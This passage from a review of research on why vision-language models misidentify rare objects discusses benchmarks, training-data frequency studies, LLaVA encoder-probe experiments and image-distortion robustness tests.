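Accuracy rises by 8 to 13 points from each band to the next, which looks much like the log-linear trend for training counts. But the accuracy levels are hard to trust. The paper's main results give overall ViQuAE scores of 37.4% for SKIP and 35.6% for RA-CM3, each below that system's score in its worst band. An average cannot be lower than all of its parts, so the two sets of figures must come from different setups or scoring rules. Mohammad and Bayazıt used a smaller and a larger version of SKIP, which may explain the mismatch. SKIP also relies on Vicuna, an open language model from 2023, so its results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

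The system may answer wrongly about the tower because it doesn't recognize it, because it recognizes it but doesn't know the date, or because its search finds nothing useful. Mohammad and Bayazıt blame the text collection, partly because the two systems have similar gaps between popular and obscure entities. That argument is weak, since both systems could also fail to recognize the same obscure entities.

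They found better evidence by giving SKIP about 140 million more passages and letting it look up unknown names in an outside database. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 52.7% on entities in the two less popular bands, but only from 70.1% to 71.4% on the rest. The gap shrank from about 25 points to 19, which suggests that missing text caused some of it. The remaining 19 points could come from poor recognition, missing facts or both.

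### Failing to recognize an object and lacking a fact about it

In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated these failures in four newer models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. All four write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers had another model, GPT-6 Luna, judge whether each wrong answer on ViQuAE came from mistaking the entity for a different one. On average across the four models, 76.3% of the errors did. When they replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. Multiplying the two figures suggests that in roughly 65% of all errors, the model knew the fact but did not recognize the entity.

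This fits the idea that conversational models depend on a second count. But Min and colleagues did not sort the entities by popularity, so their result doesn't show whether most of the recognition errors involved rare ones.

Scores on factual questions can also make recognition look better than it is. Qwen3.5-9B answered 55.9% of ViQuAE's factual questions correctly, but when asked to name the entities in the same pictures, it was right only 41.6% of the time. A model can probably guess some answers from the wording of the question. For example, a model asked when "this president" took office has a fair chance of guessing the year without knowing who is in the picture.

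A model may also give a wrong name even when it has learned the right one. Min and colleagues asked each naming question eight times and picked out the questions that a model got right in some attempts and wrong in others. They then took the reasoning from a failed attempt and inserted a distinctive visual detail just before the first wrong guess, such as Saint Peter's keys in a painting of him. Accuracy was 13.3 points higher than when the model resumed without any insertion, while a general description of the picture added only 2.1 points. In these cases the model had learned to connect the entity with its appearance but did not always use the connection. Models might well recognize objects with few training examples this unreliably, so asking only once can make a weakly learned object look like an unknown one.

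### Tests that ask only for a name

Several well-known tests measure recognition and factual knowledge together. Zhou and colleagues give the example of SimpleVQA, in which a model may fail a question about a company's founding date because it doesn't recognize the logo or because it doesn't know the date. Their test, WorldVQA, asks only for the name of what is shown, such as a bird, a landmark or a product. It has 3,500 questions in nine categories. The name has to be specific, so "dog" is wrong for a Bichon Frise.

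The pictures are also of good quality. The researchers excluded any with text that gives the answer away. They had a model check that each picture was clear enough to identify its subject, and a person who did not know the answer tried each question. They then removed the ambiguous pictures. Distortion should therefore cause few errors on WorldVQA, so it isolates failures on rare objects better than a set of everyday photographs would.

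To grade the questions by difficulty, Zhou and colleagues ran five leading models on them. They discarded the questions that all five answered correctly, and labeled a question "hard" if none did and "medium" if one or two did. They then compared these grades with MetaCLIP word frequency. The easy entities mostly had very common names, and the medium and hard ones were increasingly rare. Zhou and colleagues conclude that rarity makes the questions difficult, but a rare bird may also be hard to tell from its relatives. The grades also can't be used to measure the accuracy gap between common and rare objects, because the five models scored zero on the hard questions by definition.

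In results from January 2026, no model named half of the entities:

| Model | WorldVQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.2 |

These scores leave out questions about people, because several models refuse to identify them. The models tended to do better on sports and brands than on nature, where they often gave a general answer such as "flower". They were also badly overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro stated at least 95% confidence in more than 85% of cases, but fewer than half of its answers were right. A user could not rely on its stated confidence to spot a misidentified object.

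Scores have risen since then. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card reports that the model, released in July 2026, scored 51.0% on a version of the test that requires an answer to every question. Scores in the same comparison ranged from 38.5% to 56.7%. LLM Reference's *WorldVQA* page (2026), which collects published scores, lists 53.0% for ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro in October. Its highest entry is 58.1%, from May, apparently for StepFun's Step 3.7 Flash. Small differences between these scores mean little because the test conditions vary. The same page lists about 56% for Kimi K2.6, which is higher than the score of its successor, Kimi K3.

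Min and colleagues used WorldVQA to check whether distinctive objects are easier to name. Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered 30.3% of the questions whose pictures contained a detail that pointed to the entity, and 16.3% of the others. Wen and colleagues likewise found that CLIP has most trouble with objects that have close look-alikes. However, Min and colleagues accepted a detail only if GPT-6 Luna could name the entity from a description of that detail, without the picture. Famous entities are more likely to pass that check, so popularity may explain part of the difference.

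When training data is secret, researchers can also test models on things too new to be in it. *Worldwide LiveVQA* (2026) draws on news, videos and academic material from August to December 2025, and scores entity naming separately from multi-step questions. Without a search tool, the 15 models tested did little better than chance. If a model's training ended before August 2025, its training data must contain no examples of a product launched that autumn. The method is less certain for familiar people and places in new stories, because they may already be in the training data.

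The same researchers then trained models on some of the new material. The models recalled more of it, but the improvement was fragile when the pictures were rotated or flipped. Distortion may therefore affect recognition of newly learned objects more than recognition of well-known ones, though the study was not designed to compare the two.

### Reasoning and search on rare entities

Newer models can reason at length and search the web, and either ability might make up for having few training examples. Pengpun and colleagues tested both with MERLIN-RARE, a set of rare entities from an existing test, MERLIN. A model gets a picture and a passage in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil or Vietnamese with one phrase marked, and must give the title of the matching English Wikipedia article. In one example, the Japanese text mentions only a "cruise ship", but the photograph shows the name *Diamond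 Princess* on the hull.

The researchers tested two variants of Qwen3-VL, one that reasons before answering and one that does not, each with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. They compared the results with those of Cultural Pangea, the best earlier system on MERLIN. The table shows accuracy in percent for the versions with 8 billion parameters (7 billion for Cultural Pangea). For the rare groups, accuracy without search is calculated as accuracy with search minus the reported gain.

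| Entities tested | Cultural Pangea | Qwen3-VL with reasoning | Qwen3-VL with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.1 | 84.2 | 87.9 |
| Fewest language editions | 47.6 | 45.1 | 63.9 |
| Fewest Wikidata facts | 44.0 | 49.5 | 66.1 |
| Fewest Wikipedia categories | 41.2 | 50.9 | 59.5 |

Reasoning alone barely changed accuracy on the rare groups. Without search, the reasoning variant scored 1.4 points lower than the non-reasoning variant on entities with the fewest language editions and 0.9 points higher on those with the fewest Wikidata facts. Neither difference was statistically significant. Adding search to the reasoning variant raised accuracy by 18.8 points on the entities with the fewest language editions, compared with 3.8 points on the full test. We would expect this pattern if the models had never learned much about these entities, because reasoning can only draw on what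 a model has learned or been given. The inserted details in Min and colleagues' experiment helped because those models could already name the entity some of the time.

Search can also lower overall accuracy. When the variant without reasoning used a simple keyword search, its accuracy rose 12.6 points on the entities with the fewest language editions but fell 4.9 points overall. Pengpun and colleagues found that it searched repeatedly without evaluating the results, and irrelevant articles led it to wrong answers on questions it would otherwise have got right. With a second family of models, GLM-4.6V-Flash, search improved accuracy on all 15 rare groups, and 11 of the gains were statistically significant.

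MERLIN-RARE only partly tests recognition, since the passage often supplies a name to search for. Some errors have nothing to do with the picture, such as when the model read a Japanese newspaper abbreviation for the United States as a surname. Someone who photographs an unfamiliar object usually has no accompanying text, so search might help them less. Every entity in MERLIN has an English Wikipedia article, so the test leaves out the many household items that don't have one.

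### Progress since 2024

Progress is clearest on WorldVQA, where GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 22.2% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.4% under the same conditions. Later models reportedly score between 50% and 60%, so the best models now name more than twice as many of the benchmark's entities as GPT-4o did.

That does not show that the gap between common and rare objects has narrowed. WorldVQA left out the questions that all five of its grading models could answer and removed some of the other easy ones, and the newer scores are not broken down by rarity. None of these tests used the same common and rare objects on models from 2024 through 2026. In Pengpun and colleagues' results, the gap between scores on the full test and on the entities with the fewest language editions was about 33 points for Cultural Pangea, 39 for Qwen3-VL with reasoning alone and 24 for Qwen3-VL with reasoning and search.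 For the entities with the fewest Wikidata facts, the gaps were 37, 35 and 22 points, in the same order. Most of the narrowing came from search, and both models date from 2025.

Even a well-designed comparison of older and newer models can't show why the newer ones improved if the training counts are secret. Suppose a new model recognizes an obscure warbler that its predecessor missed. The developers may have added thousands of pictures of the bird, or the new model may have learned more from the same few, and the warbler's page views would be the same either way. Added pictures would support the rare-object explanation, while learning more from the same few would mean that rarity matters less than it used to.

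## Experiments that rule out prompts, training method and lost visual information

Researchers can study LLaVA-1.5 in ways they cannot study a closed model, because its developers published its training data and its image encoder is a CLIP model that anyone can test separately. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used it to find out why conversational VLMs classify images worse than the encoders inside them. They checked the possible causes one at a time: the prompt, the method of choosing an answer, the loss of visual information inside the model, the training method and, last, the training data.

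### The gap between LLaVA and its encoder

The researchers gave ten conversational VLMs four image-classification tests: ImageNet, 102 kinds of flower, 196 models of car, and Caltech101, which has 101 mostly broad classes. They asked each model "What type of object is in this photo?", first without a list of class names and then with one. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column gives the zero-shot accuracy of LLaVA's encoder, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14.

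| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B, no list | LLaVA-1.5-7B, with list | GPT-4 Turbo, with list | CLIP encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22.8 | list too long | 60.6 | 74.8 |
| Flowers | 5.9 | 10.2 | 79.9 | 76.0 |
| Cars | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 |
| Caltech101 | 47.1 | 62.1 | 94.2 | 95.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo's encoder is secret, so only the LLaVA columns compare a model with its own encoder.

The zeros for cars are misleading because an answer counted as correct only if it contained the full class name, which in this test includes the model year, as in "Audi TTS Coupe 2012". The answer "a silver Audi" got no credit. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.1% on the same pictures without the list. Strict marking probably matters less on ImageNet, where accepting synonyms raised the models' scores by only about 2 to 3 points. But correct general answers, such as "dog" for a Samoyed, still got no credit when synonyms were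 accepted.

### Prompts, shorter lists and probability scoring

Rewording the question made little difference to LLaVA's accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from 19.7% to 22.8% across three wordings. Adding "let's think step by step" raised its score on flowers from 10.2% to 18.1%, still far below the encoder's 76.0%.

A long list of names might confuse a language model, so Zhang and colleagues also tested shorter lists, each containing the right name and randomly chosen wrong names. With 100 ImageNet names, LLaVA scored 46.6% and CLIP 92.7%. With two names, the scores were 94.3% and 99.8%. The gap shrank from 46 points to less than 6, but LLaVA still made about 28 times as many errors as CLIP. On flowers, LLaVA chose correctly between two names only 67.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

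The next possibility was that LLaVA favored the right class but expressed it in words that matched no name on the list. To get around this, the researchers calculated how likely LLaVA was to produce each class name after the picture and the question, and took the likeliest name as its answer. This raised accuracy on ImageNet to 35.3%. They then corrected for names that the language model tends to produce whatever the picture shows, using the score

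$$\text{score}(c)=t\cdot p(c\mid\text{image, prompt})+(1-t)\cdot p(c\mid\text{prompt}).$$

When $t$ is greater than 1, the second term is negative, so a name scores lower the more likely it is without the picture. Suppose "walking stick" has a probability of 0.30 with the picture and 0.25 without it, while "guide cane" has probabilities of 0.25 and 0.02. With $t=1.5$, "walking stick" scores 0.325 and "guide cane" scores 0.365, so the rarer name ranks higher.

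The correction brought LLaVA to 47.6% on ImageNet, its best result without further training. The gain of 12 points suggests that a preference for certain names caused some of the errors. But the encoder's 74.8% was still 27 points higher. The method is also impractical because it needs a separate calculation for each of 1,000 names, which limited the researchers to 1,000 pictures per test.

### Reading the class from the last layer

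The language model might lose visual detail as it processes the encoder's features. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running labeled training pictures through LLaVA and recording the features in its last layer, which it uses to produce its next piece of text. Without changing LLaVA, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict each picture's class from those features alone. A linear probe can only weight and add up the features it receives, so it succeeds only if they already separate the classes fairly well.

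The probe scored 77.1% on ImageNet, slightly above the encoder's zero-shot score of 74.8%, but the comparison favors the probe because it learned from 1.28 million labeled pictures. A similar classifier trained directly on the encoder's features scored 85.2%, about 8 points higher than the probe. Some information was therefore harder to extract at the last layer, but this loss is too small to explain why LLaVA's own answers were so much worse.

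The probe's score depended heavily on which part of the last layer it used. LLaVA processes its input as a sequence of tokens, here 576 pieces of the picture and the surrounding pieces of text. On the flower test, a probe that used the final token scored 94.5%, and one that used the average of all tokens scored 96.2%. Most probes that used a single earlier token scored below 26%.

### Training with the ordinary text objective

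Most image classifiers learn to choose from a fixed set of classes, while LLaVA learns to predict the next piece of text. The researchers checked whether learning to predict text was poorly suited to classification by training LLaVA further on each test's training pictures, with the usual question followed by the class name as the answer. In the main version, they changed only the projector between the encoder and the language model.

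| Test | LLaVA's best score without further training (%) | Probe on LLaVA's last layer (%) | LLaVA after projector training (%) | Linear classifier on the CLIP encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 47.6 | 77.1 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| Flowers | 26.8 | 96.2 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| Cars | 48.8 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Caltech101 | 85.6 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 97.6 |

After this training, LLaVA did about as well as a classifier built directly on its encoder, so predicting text is an adequate way to learn image classes. Training the projector was enough to achieve this, so the encoder must already have distinguished most of the classes and the language model must already have been able to name them, but LLaVA lacked the connection between the two.

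### How often each name appeared in LLaVA's training data

LLaVA-1.5 learned that connection from about 558,000 captioned pictures and then about 665,000 instruction-and-answer examples. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet class name appeared in the text of both sets. LLaVA correctly named 82.7% of the pictures from classes with more than 10,000 mentions, but only 3.0% of those from classes with fewer than 10.

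The Spearman correlation between mentions and accuracy was 0.76, where 1 means that ranking the classes by count and by accuracy gives the same order. It was 0.69 on Caltech101 and 0.40 on flowers. It could not be calculated on cars because LLaVA scored zero on all of them. The Pearson correlation on ImageNet, which measures how well a straight line fits the raw numbers, was only 0.35. A low value would be expected if accuracy rises with the logarithm of the count, as it does for CLIP.

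On ImageNet, the CLIP encoder's accuracy did not rise with how often LLaVA's training data mentioned a class (correlation −0.13). This makes it more likely that low counts cause LLaVA's errors. If the rarely mentioned classes were simply harder to recognize, the encoder should have done worse on them too, since it received the same pictures. The studies of web data had no such control for difficulty. The argument is weaker for flowers, where the encoder's accuracy also rose somewhat with LLaVA's counts (correlation 0.30). The ImageNet result does not mean that CLIP is unaffected by rarity, because the counts came from LLaVA's training data, not CLIP's.

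Second, the correlation on ImageNet fell to −0.02 after LLaVA was trained on ImageNet, which has roughly 1,300 training pictures for most classes. The test pictures and the encoder were unchanged, so the classes LLaVA had been missing were learnable. This is closer to experimental evidence than a correlation alone, because the researchers changed the training data and the pattern disappeared.

However, the change affected every class at once, and it also taught LLaVA how specific its answers should be. Before the training, LLaVA may have recognized a Samoyed but answered "dog". General names like "banana" are common in captions and easy to match, while breed names are rare and easy to replace with something broader, so part of the original correlation may come from how the model answers. A stricter test would add pictures for only half of the rare classes. Gideoni and colleagues came closer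 to that by leaving chosen concepts out of this stage of training.

The added examples could also be captions instead of classification questions. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA on captions written by GPT-4 that included the class name, such as "A guinea pig playing in the grass". LLaVA then used the right name in 92.0% of its captions for flowers, 85.4% for cars and 95.7% for Caltech101. These scores are 2 to 6 points below those from classification data, but far higher than LLaVA's original scores on flowers and cars.

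### Familiar to the encoder but unnamed by the language model

How often an object appears in LLaVA's alignment data (captioned pictures and instruction examples) therefore matters separately from how often it appears in the encoder's training data. If an object appeared in one of every 100,000 examples in both, the encoder would get about 4,000 examples of it from CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs, and the language model would get about 12 from LLaVA's 1.2 million examples. The encoder could learn the object well while the language model learned almost nothing about what to call it.

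The guide cane may be rare in both. If it appeared as often as it does in LAION-400M's captions, 1.2 million examples would contain less than one mention of it. Adding guide canes to the alignment data would help only if the encoder's features already distinguished them from walking sticks. Researchers can check this in a public model by testing the encoder alone, with "guide cane" and "walking stick" among the candidate names, or by training a probe on its features.

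When a model can't name an object, it also has more trouble using facts it has learned about that object. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues built ImageWikiQA, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about ImageNet objects. For example, a model is shown a guinea pig and must choose where the animal comes from. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and the researchers kept only those it answered correctly when told the object's name and incorrectly when given neither the name nor a picture. When given the picture instead of the name, GPT-4 answered 61.2% correctly.

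LLaVA answered 38.0% of questions correctly from the pictures and 55.9% when told the names. It still got many wrong with the names, so it often lacked the fact as well. After training on ImageNet together with its original instruction data, it scored 49.8% from the pictures, so better recognition closed about two thirds of the gap. Training on ImageNet alone lowered its score to 30.6%, because it lost some of its ability to answer other kinds of question.

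### Newer models and corrected labels

Since LLaVA-1.5 came out in 2023, several groups have asked whether the gap persists in newer models. In *Revisiting MLLMs* (2024), Liu, Xiao and colleagues gave models 26 possible names for each picture, with the wrong ones chosen at random. Qwen2-VL averaged 95.0% on four general tests and 91.2% on six fine-grained ones, almost the same as DFN-CLIP, the kind of encoder it uses. But on birds, Qwen2-VL scored 79.5% and DFN-CLIP scored 96.1%. LLaVA-OneVision, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, scored 53.9% on birds, while SigLIP, the kind of encoder it uses, scored 93.7%.

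Liu and colleagues credit better language models and more varied training data for the progress. They also added food-related examples from LLaVA-OneVision's data to LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, which made LLaVA-1.5 better at naming food. Because the extra examples covered only food, this result supports the frequency explanation more directly than training on all of ImageNet does.

Random wrong answers make a test easy because few resemble the object. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026), by Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, who had all worked on the 2024 study, used five-choice questions with wrong names that were hard for another CLIP model to rule out. Qwen2-VL scored 4.6 points below its encoder on these questions. Molmo, which uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA-1.5, scored 68.4%, compared with 86.7% for the encoder.

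Ghosh and colleagues rebuilt LLaVA step by step to find out what closes the gap. Their starting version, without caption training, averaged 52.8%. Adding caption training, a newer language model and a better encoder raised the average to 68.0%, and also training the language model during the captioning stage raised it to 73.4%. A Qwen2-VL base model with the same final instruction training reached 85.5%. They attribute most of the remaining 12 points to the amount of earlier training, which was 1.4 trillion tokens for Qwen2-VL and at most several hundred million for their model. They lacked the resources to test this, and they did not count how often each class appeared in the training data. Their results are therefore consistent with the frequency explanation but do not separate it from the general benefits of more training.

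In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the gap comes from bad labels and bad scoring. They relabeled the ImageNet test pictures for 625 classes and allowed several correct labels for a picture showing several objects. They also criticize Zhang and colleagues for requiring an exact class name. Kisel and colleagues instead matched any answer not on the list of classes to the class name with the most similar text embedding.

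| Model | Accuracy with original labels (%) | Accuracy with corrected labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 62.0 | 70.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 64.3 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| SigLIP | 82.4 | 86.5 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 84.1 | 87.1 |

The corrections helped the conversational models most but did not close the gap. LLaVA-OneVision was 20 points behind SigLIP with the original labels and 16 points behind with the corrected ones. Kisel and colleagues fairly criticize exact matching, which probably explains some of LLaVA-1.5's very low scores. Their criticism doesn't apply to the 47.6% from probability scoring, which always selects a name from the list. The relabeling also left out most of the wildlife classes that only an expert can tell apart, so it provides little evidence about the kinds of object for which rarity seems to reduce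 accuracy most.

### Where the frequency explanation is incomplete

These newer studies compare models with encoders, but they do not repeat the frequency analysis on a newer model's data. The second such analysis, *From Head to Tail* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2025), also used LLaVA-1.5. It counted nouns and visible objects in the model's instruction data and concluded that rare ones account for most of the model's failures on two question-answering tests. The figures are less clear. When the failures are sorted by how common the words or objects involved are, the rarer half covers more than 99% of all the words and objects counted, so the other half involves the most common ones, which make up less than 1%. Common objects also come up in more questions, so a count of failures cannot replace an accuracy rate for each level of frequency.

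Their experiment is more persuasive. They replaced some of the repetitive common examples with generated examples of rare things, keeping the dataset the same size. LLaVA's average score on 11 tests rose by 4.36% of its original value, although most of these tests do not measure whether a model can name unusual objects.

Zhang and colleagues' probe result, that most classes can still be read from the last layer, also seems to conflict with *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025). Chandhok and colleagues trained probes to identify dog breeds at three points in LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy was 91.9% at the encoder and 88.7% after the projector, but only 25.9% at the language model's output. LLaVA's written answers were right 19.9% of the time. The two groups may have read different tokens, which made a large difference on the flower test, and Chandhok and colleagues' prompts also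 included a list of choices. In both studies, the encoder contained far more information than the answers revealed. Chandhok and colleagues also blame the training data, because only 0.17% of LLaVA's instruction examples, or about 1,100, concern dog breeds.

*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder problem for the frequency explanation. LLaVA's accuracy on true-or-false questions about bird species ranged from about 30% for some species to almost 90% for others. Training on equal numbers of examples of each species made accuracy consistently high, which suggests, like the ImageNet result, that the difficult species were learnable. But a search of LLaVA's original training data found almost none of the species, and counts near zero for every species cannot explain why accuracy varied so much between them.

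Yu and colleagues suggest that the differences come from what the language model learned from text. It may more easily connect a picture with a species that people often write about, even without paired examples. The same could be true of ImageNet, since names that are rare in LLaVA's data are probably also rare in ordinary text. Comparing LLaVA with its encoder does not rule this out, because the encoder does not have to produce words. To test it, researchers would have to compare classes with similar counts in text but different counts in the alignment data.

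Yu and colleagues also found that newer models leave visual information unused. On overhead images of aircraft, a probe on Qwen3-VL's visual features scored 96.0%, while the model answered 71.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, even though the probe had to choose among all the classes and the model had only a few options. They attribute the gap to a scarcity of such specialized subjects in the training data, and further training on them improved the answers. Some information is lost in LLaVA's projector, however. Probes scored 3.4 points lower on average after the projector than before it, and part of that loss disappeared when the researchers retrained the projector on text that named the exact breed or model.

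Models also fail to use visual information about very common things, so unused information alone does not show that rarity caused an error. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied questions about the color, material and shape of objects in more than 6,000 pictures. They checked whether the features for the relevant part of the picture favored the right word, such as "red", over the alternatives. By their estimate, the features contained the evidence needed for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Color words are among the most common in captions, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain those mistakes. Making the models give more weight to the part of the picture showing the object corrected errors where the evidence seemed to be present twice as often as errors where it seemed to be missing.

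To explain why names matter so much, *VLMs Need Words* (2026) hypothesizes that a VLM replaces a thing it can name with the name and then works mostly in language, so it handles visual details poorly when it has no word for them. If so, a missing name could also hurt performance on tasks that don't require naming, such as deciding whether two unfamiliar shapes match.

Zhang and colleagues used ordinary benchmark pictures and did not blur, rotate or crop them, so their study does not show how much distortion adds to the errors. A probe like theirs could help find out, because it should fail along with the model if blur has destroyed the details that distinguish one cereal box from another, but succeed if those details are intact and only the alignment data is lacking.

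## Experiments that distort an image and leave the object unchanged

To measure the effect of distortion by itself, researchers take a picture that a model handles well, damage it by a known amount and ask the same question again. They might rotate it by 5, 15 and 30 degrees, for example, or blur it more and more strongly. The object stays the same, and so does the number of times it appeared in the training data. If the answer changes from right to wrong, neither can explain the change. The usual measure is the drop,

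$$\Delta=\text{accuracy on clean pictures}-\text{accuracy on distorted pictures},$$

which researchers calculate separately for each distortion and strength.

How often an object appears in the training data may still affect how much accuracy drops, but an experiment can test this only if it compares rare and common objects.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of distortion at five strengths to ImageNet's validation images to create a test called ImageNet-C. The distortions cover noise, blur, weather such as fog and snow, and digital faults such as JPEG compression. A program adds the distortions, so every distorted image has an undistorted original.

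ResNet-50, a classifier from 2015, made about a quarter fewer errors on the distorted pictures than the older AlexNet. But it was also much better on clean pictures, and its accuracy fell at least as much when the pictures were distorted. The drop matters as well as the accuracy because a model can do better on distorted pictures by being better at recognizing objects in general, without being less sensitive to distortion.

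CLIP is sensitive to these distortions too. In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) tested a ViT-L/14 model on ImageNet-C at the highest distortion strength. Its accuracy averaged 39.6%, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 74.8% for the same encoder design on ordinary ImageNet pictures. In the *Mint* test, accuracy was 25.3% under glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, 27.4% under Gaussian noise, 34.6% when the picture was out of focus and 53.5% under pixelation. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports that most of the distortions noticeably reduce CLIP's accuracy even at the mildest strength.

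ImageNet-C contains no rotated or cropped pictures, although both faults are common in photographs taken by blind people. Newer tests include them.

### Which distortions do the most harm

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It covers 11 conversational models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. It uses 42 distortions, each at three strengths, and seven simple changes with no strength setting, such as flipping the picture or inverting its colors. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, and 532 from the harder MMMU-Pro. The table shows the average drop on MMBench, in percentage points, for two families.

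| Distortion | Qwen3-VL, mild | Qwen3-VL, strong | InternVL3.5, mild | InternVL3.5, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

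Elastic warping stretches and squeezes small regions of the image, zoom blur imitates a camera moving toward the object, and shot noise is the grain of a low-light photograph. Enlargement is harder to interpret because it removes no detail by itself. The damage must come either from the interpolated pixels, which is Saxena and colleagues' explanation, or from the way a model shrinks or crops an image that is too large for it.

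Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile" and that mild spatial changes often do more harm than severe changes to color or brightness. The large drops under strong warping fit the first claim. Support for the second comes mostly from glass blur, which scrambles neighboring pixels as well as blurring them, and mild geometric changes do not generally do more harm than strong noise. Mild glass blur lowered scores more than strong shot noise did for Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, but less for InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3. Mild elastic warping lowered scores by less than a point in the two model families shown, far less than strong noise did.

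Glass blur also did less damage as its strength increased. Saxena and colleagues list only the amount of blur as a setting for it, so the stronger versions may have smoothed over the scrambled pixels. A distortion that looks worse to a person is not always worse for a model. In 30% of cases on MMBench, the drop did not grow steadily from mild to strong.

Multiple-choice scores understate the harm from distortion because a model can answer many of the questions without the picture. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 88.4% on MMBench with the pictures and about 40% without them, so a distortion that made the pictures useless would lower its score by only about 48 points. Averaged over the models, strong enlargement removed about two thirds of the gain in score from having the pictures.

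The drop in accuracy also understates the number of distortion errors, because a few wrong answers turn right. Under strong distortions, 6.3% of MMBench answers went from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right, a net drop of about 4.5 points. The 6.3% is a closer measure of distortion errors.

Reasoning before answering did not help Qwen3-VL handle distorted images. Averaged over all the distortions, the 4-billion-parameter version that reasons first lost 1.8 points on MMBench, compared with about 1.9 for the ordinary version. At 8 billion parameters, the losses were 3.0 and about 2.5. The figures for the ordinary versions are calculated from the paper's summary scores. Pengpun and colleagues found that reasoning alone also did little to help models identify rare entities.

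*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested seven models on chemistry and mathematics questions that come with a picture. It applied blur, low contrast, rotation and cropping toward the center to the pictures, each at four strengths. A second experiment cropped the pictures from one side at a time. The table shows the percent accuracy of five of the models on one set of chemistry questions.

| Model | Clean | Average of the first four distortions | Average when cropped from one side |
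|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 80.3 | 70.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1 | 84.0 | 42.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5 | 43.6 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 39.4 | 39.4 | 46.9 |

For the first three models, cropping from one side hurt performance by far the most. The comparison is uneven because the crops removed up to 80% of the picture, while the rotations were at most 20 degrees. The last two rows are hard to believe as measurements of vision. Claude Opus 4.7 did better on cropped pictures than on whole ones, and on another set of chemistry questions it scored 0% with clean pictures and 13.6% with cropped ones. Rehman and Shafique got 0% again when they repeated the test and argue that it is not a programming error, but they do not settle on a cause. A problem with the answer format seems more likely than a benefit from missing most of the picture.

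In a much smaller experiment, reported in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) tested whether compressed models, which developers shrink to run on phones and other small devices, are more sensitive to blur. Erol compared a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B stored at low numerical precision with SmolVLM2-500M, which has about one fifteenth as many parameters. Erol chose 100 pictures that both models had answered correctly and blurred them once, at moderate strength. Each model then got three wrong. With so few pictures, the true drop in accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to about 7 points, so the result cannot rule out a difference between the models.

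Qwen2.5-VL-7B at its original precision got 97 of the same pictures right before and after blurring. Compression may therefore have made the model more sensitive to blur, but the difference is only three pictures. The test was also lenient. Pictures that two models both get right are probably easy, and for pictures with captions, an answer counted as correct if it matched just one important word.

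### What blur, cropping and rotation do to a picture

Blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it, so fine detail disappears first. For a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$, a pattern of stripes that repeats every $\lambda$ pixels keeps a fraction

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

of its contrast. With $\sigma=2$, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep 82% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep less than 1%. A model that needs only the outline of a mug can therefore tolerate much more blur than one that has to tell two flavors of cereal apart. The size of the object in the picture matters for the same reason, since the same blur removes more from a small object than from a large one.

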